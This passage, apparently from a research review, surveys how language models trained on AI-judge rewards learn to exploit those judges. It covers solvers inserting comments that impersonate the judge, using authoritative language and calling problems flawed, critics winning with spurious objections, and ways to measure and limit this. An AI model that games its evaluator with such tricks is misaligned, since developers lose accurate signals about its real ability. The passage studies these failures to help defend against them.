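The solver's methods support this interpretation. Without a critic, it began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

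Such tricks may be easier to learn than mathematics because the same trick works on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems. Rewards from the judge carried over better to new problems, which suggests skill at convincing the judge depends less on the particular problem.

Part of debate's advantage may arise simply because its solver had trained less intensively, at any given point, than the solver without a critic. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. It might therefore have needed more time to discover the same tricks. However, comparisons of earlier and later versions suggest that both players had stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, which counts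 against this explanation. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would test it directly.

Two other changes made matters worse. When the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster. Requiring the solver to write short numbered steps made the parts of a solution easier to check, but this wasn't enough to protect the judge, and the solver's accuracy peaked lower and then fell sooner.

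### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic was also learning to persuade the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer ones. The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. This kept the debate balanced, but it may have stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

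Even with the limits, the critic still quibbled about the wording of problems, though it also often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. The standard instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because its reward depended on persuading the judge to reject them.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend this arrangement in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so in their view a dishonest critic is acceptable if it improves that answer. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that the critic's bold type, capital letters and talk of "irrefutable" flaws look like attempts to exploit the judge.

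A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a less reassuring result. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse over time.

Wells and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and easier mathematics problems than the DeepMind experiment did. The model could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already assess most solutions correctly. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it some room to improve. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to point out, so it may have more to gain from inventing some. In the DeepMind experiment, both the solver and the critic still had a lot to learn about the task.

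The results are also less contradictory than they look, because the DeepMind critic exploited the judge too, until the researchers limited its critiques. And a solver can keep improving while its judge gets worse. Suppose a harsh critic persuades the judge to accept only 40% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. A correct solution is four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, and J is 0.3, so training still rewards correct solutions. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts 2% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, J falls to 0.01 and the solver learns almost nothing. This may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits.

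It is unclear how much the critic needs to train, if at all. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment by Gould and colleagues that imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. In the DeepMind team's own preliminary experiments, by contrast, using critics that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using none.

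### Does a better judge slow the exploitation?

Solvers generally take longer to exploit a more capable judge, or exploit it less. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the solver exploited it faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With that extra round, accuracy was nearly as high as with the full-strength judge and a single critique. The extra round did not help the full-strength judge.

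*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared 12 pairings of small models on school mathematics problems. Within each model family, the larger judge ended up approving fewer wrong answers. For the smallest system, the false approval rate rose by 98% of the largest possible increase with a 1.5B Qwen judge. With a 7B Qwen judge, the figure was 37%. Size wasn't the only factor, because the figures for similar-sized judges from two other families were 67% and 85%.

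It is less clear whether the gap in ability between the system and its judge also matters. In two comparisons that Wang had chosen in advance, systems exploited the judge sooner when the gap in the judge's favour was larger, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger gap slowed exploitation. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own ability. Only one judge was smaller than the system it judged, and it could solve the problems about as well as that system.

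Better judges may also lead to more sophisticated exploits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that don't. Only the systems trained with reasoning judges did well when a stronger judge evaluated them, partly because they produced adversarial outputs that also worked on other strong judges, such as GPT-4.1. A developer who relied on one of those judges for the final test might not notice these exploits.

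### Why error rates measured before training mislead

Developers usually choose a judge by measuring its error rates on a fixed set of outputs. Training then changes the outputs, so those rates can go out of date. The same can happen in recalibration, or when Irving's debaters steer towards questions that people get wrong.

A judge can miss more errors when the system it judges is stronger, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker systems but only 17% of those from stronger ones. The study didn't involve training on the judge's verdicts, but a judge could similarly miss more errors as a system improves during training.

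A judge with a lower error rate can do more harm. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the judge approved wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. They then halved this range, so that the judge approved wrong answers on only one side. The new judge made fewer false approvals at the start, but the models trained on its verdicts ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. One likely reason is that errors in both directions partly cancelled out, while errors on one side consistently pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate.

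The outcome of training also depends on how often the system produces the exploitable feature at the start. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common at first and usually came with wrong answers led to collapse. Rare phrases that came with wrong answers tended to disappear before they did harm. Phrases that came with correct answers could spread even if they were rare, and accuracy then stalled. The same false approval rate can therefore affect two systems differently, depending on what each tends to produce when training begins.

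Researchers have had little success predicting the outcome. Wang chose a promising measure from the first eight pairings and tested it on three new judges. It did no better than a simple measure of how well each judge initially told correct answers from wrong ones, and three judges were too few to show which was more useful. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a far more accurate checking program improved the trained system by only 0.8 points. They recommend measuring both error rates on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing the judge with deliberate attempts to fool it.

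Occasional access to the truth can also help during training. Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the faulty judge with an accurate one at every tenth step largely prevented accuracy from stalling, but preventing collapse required an accurate judge at every second step. In most cases the models still learned the behaviour that fooled the faulty judge, whose false approval rate rose to nearly 100%. But they learned to combine that behaviour with correct arithmetic. Once the faulty judge approved everything, it no longer favoured any answer over another, so the models learned from the accurate judge alone.
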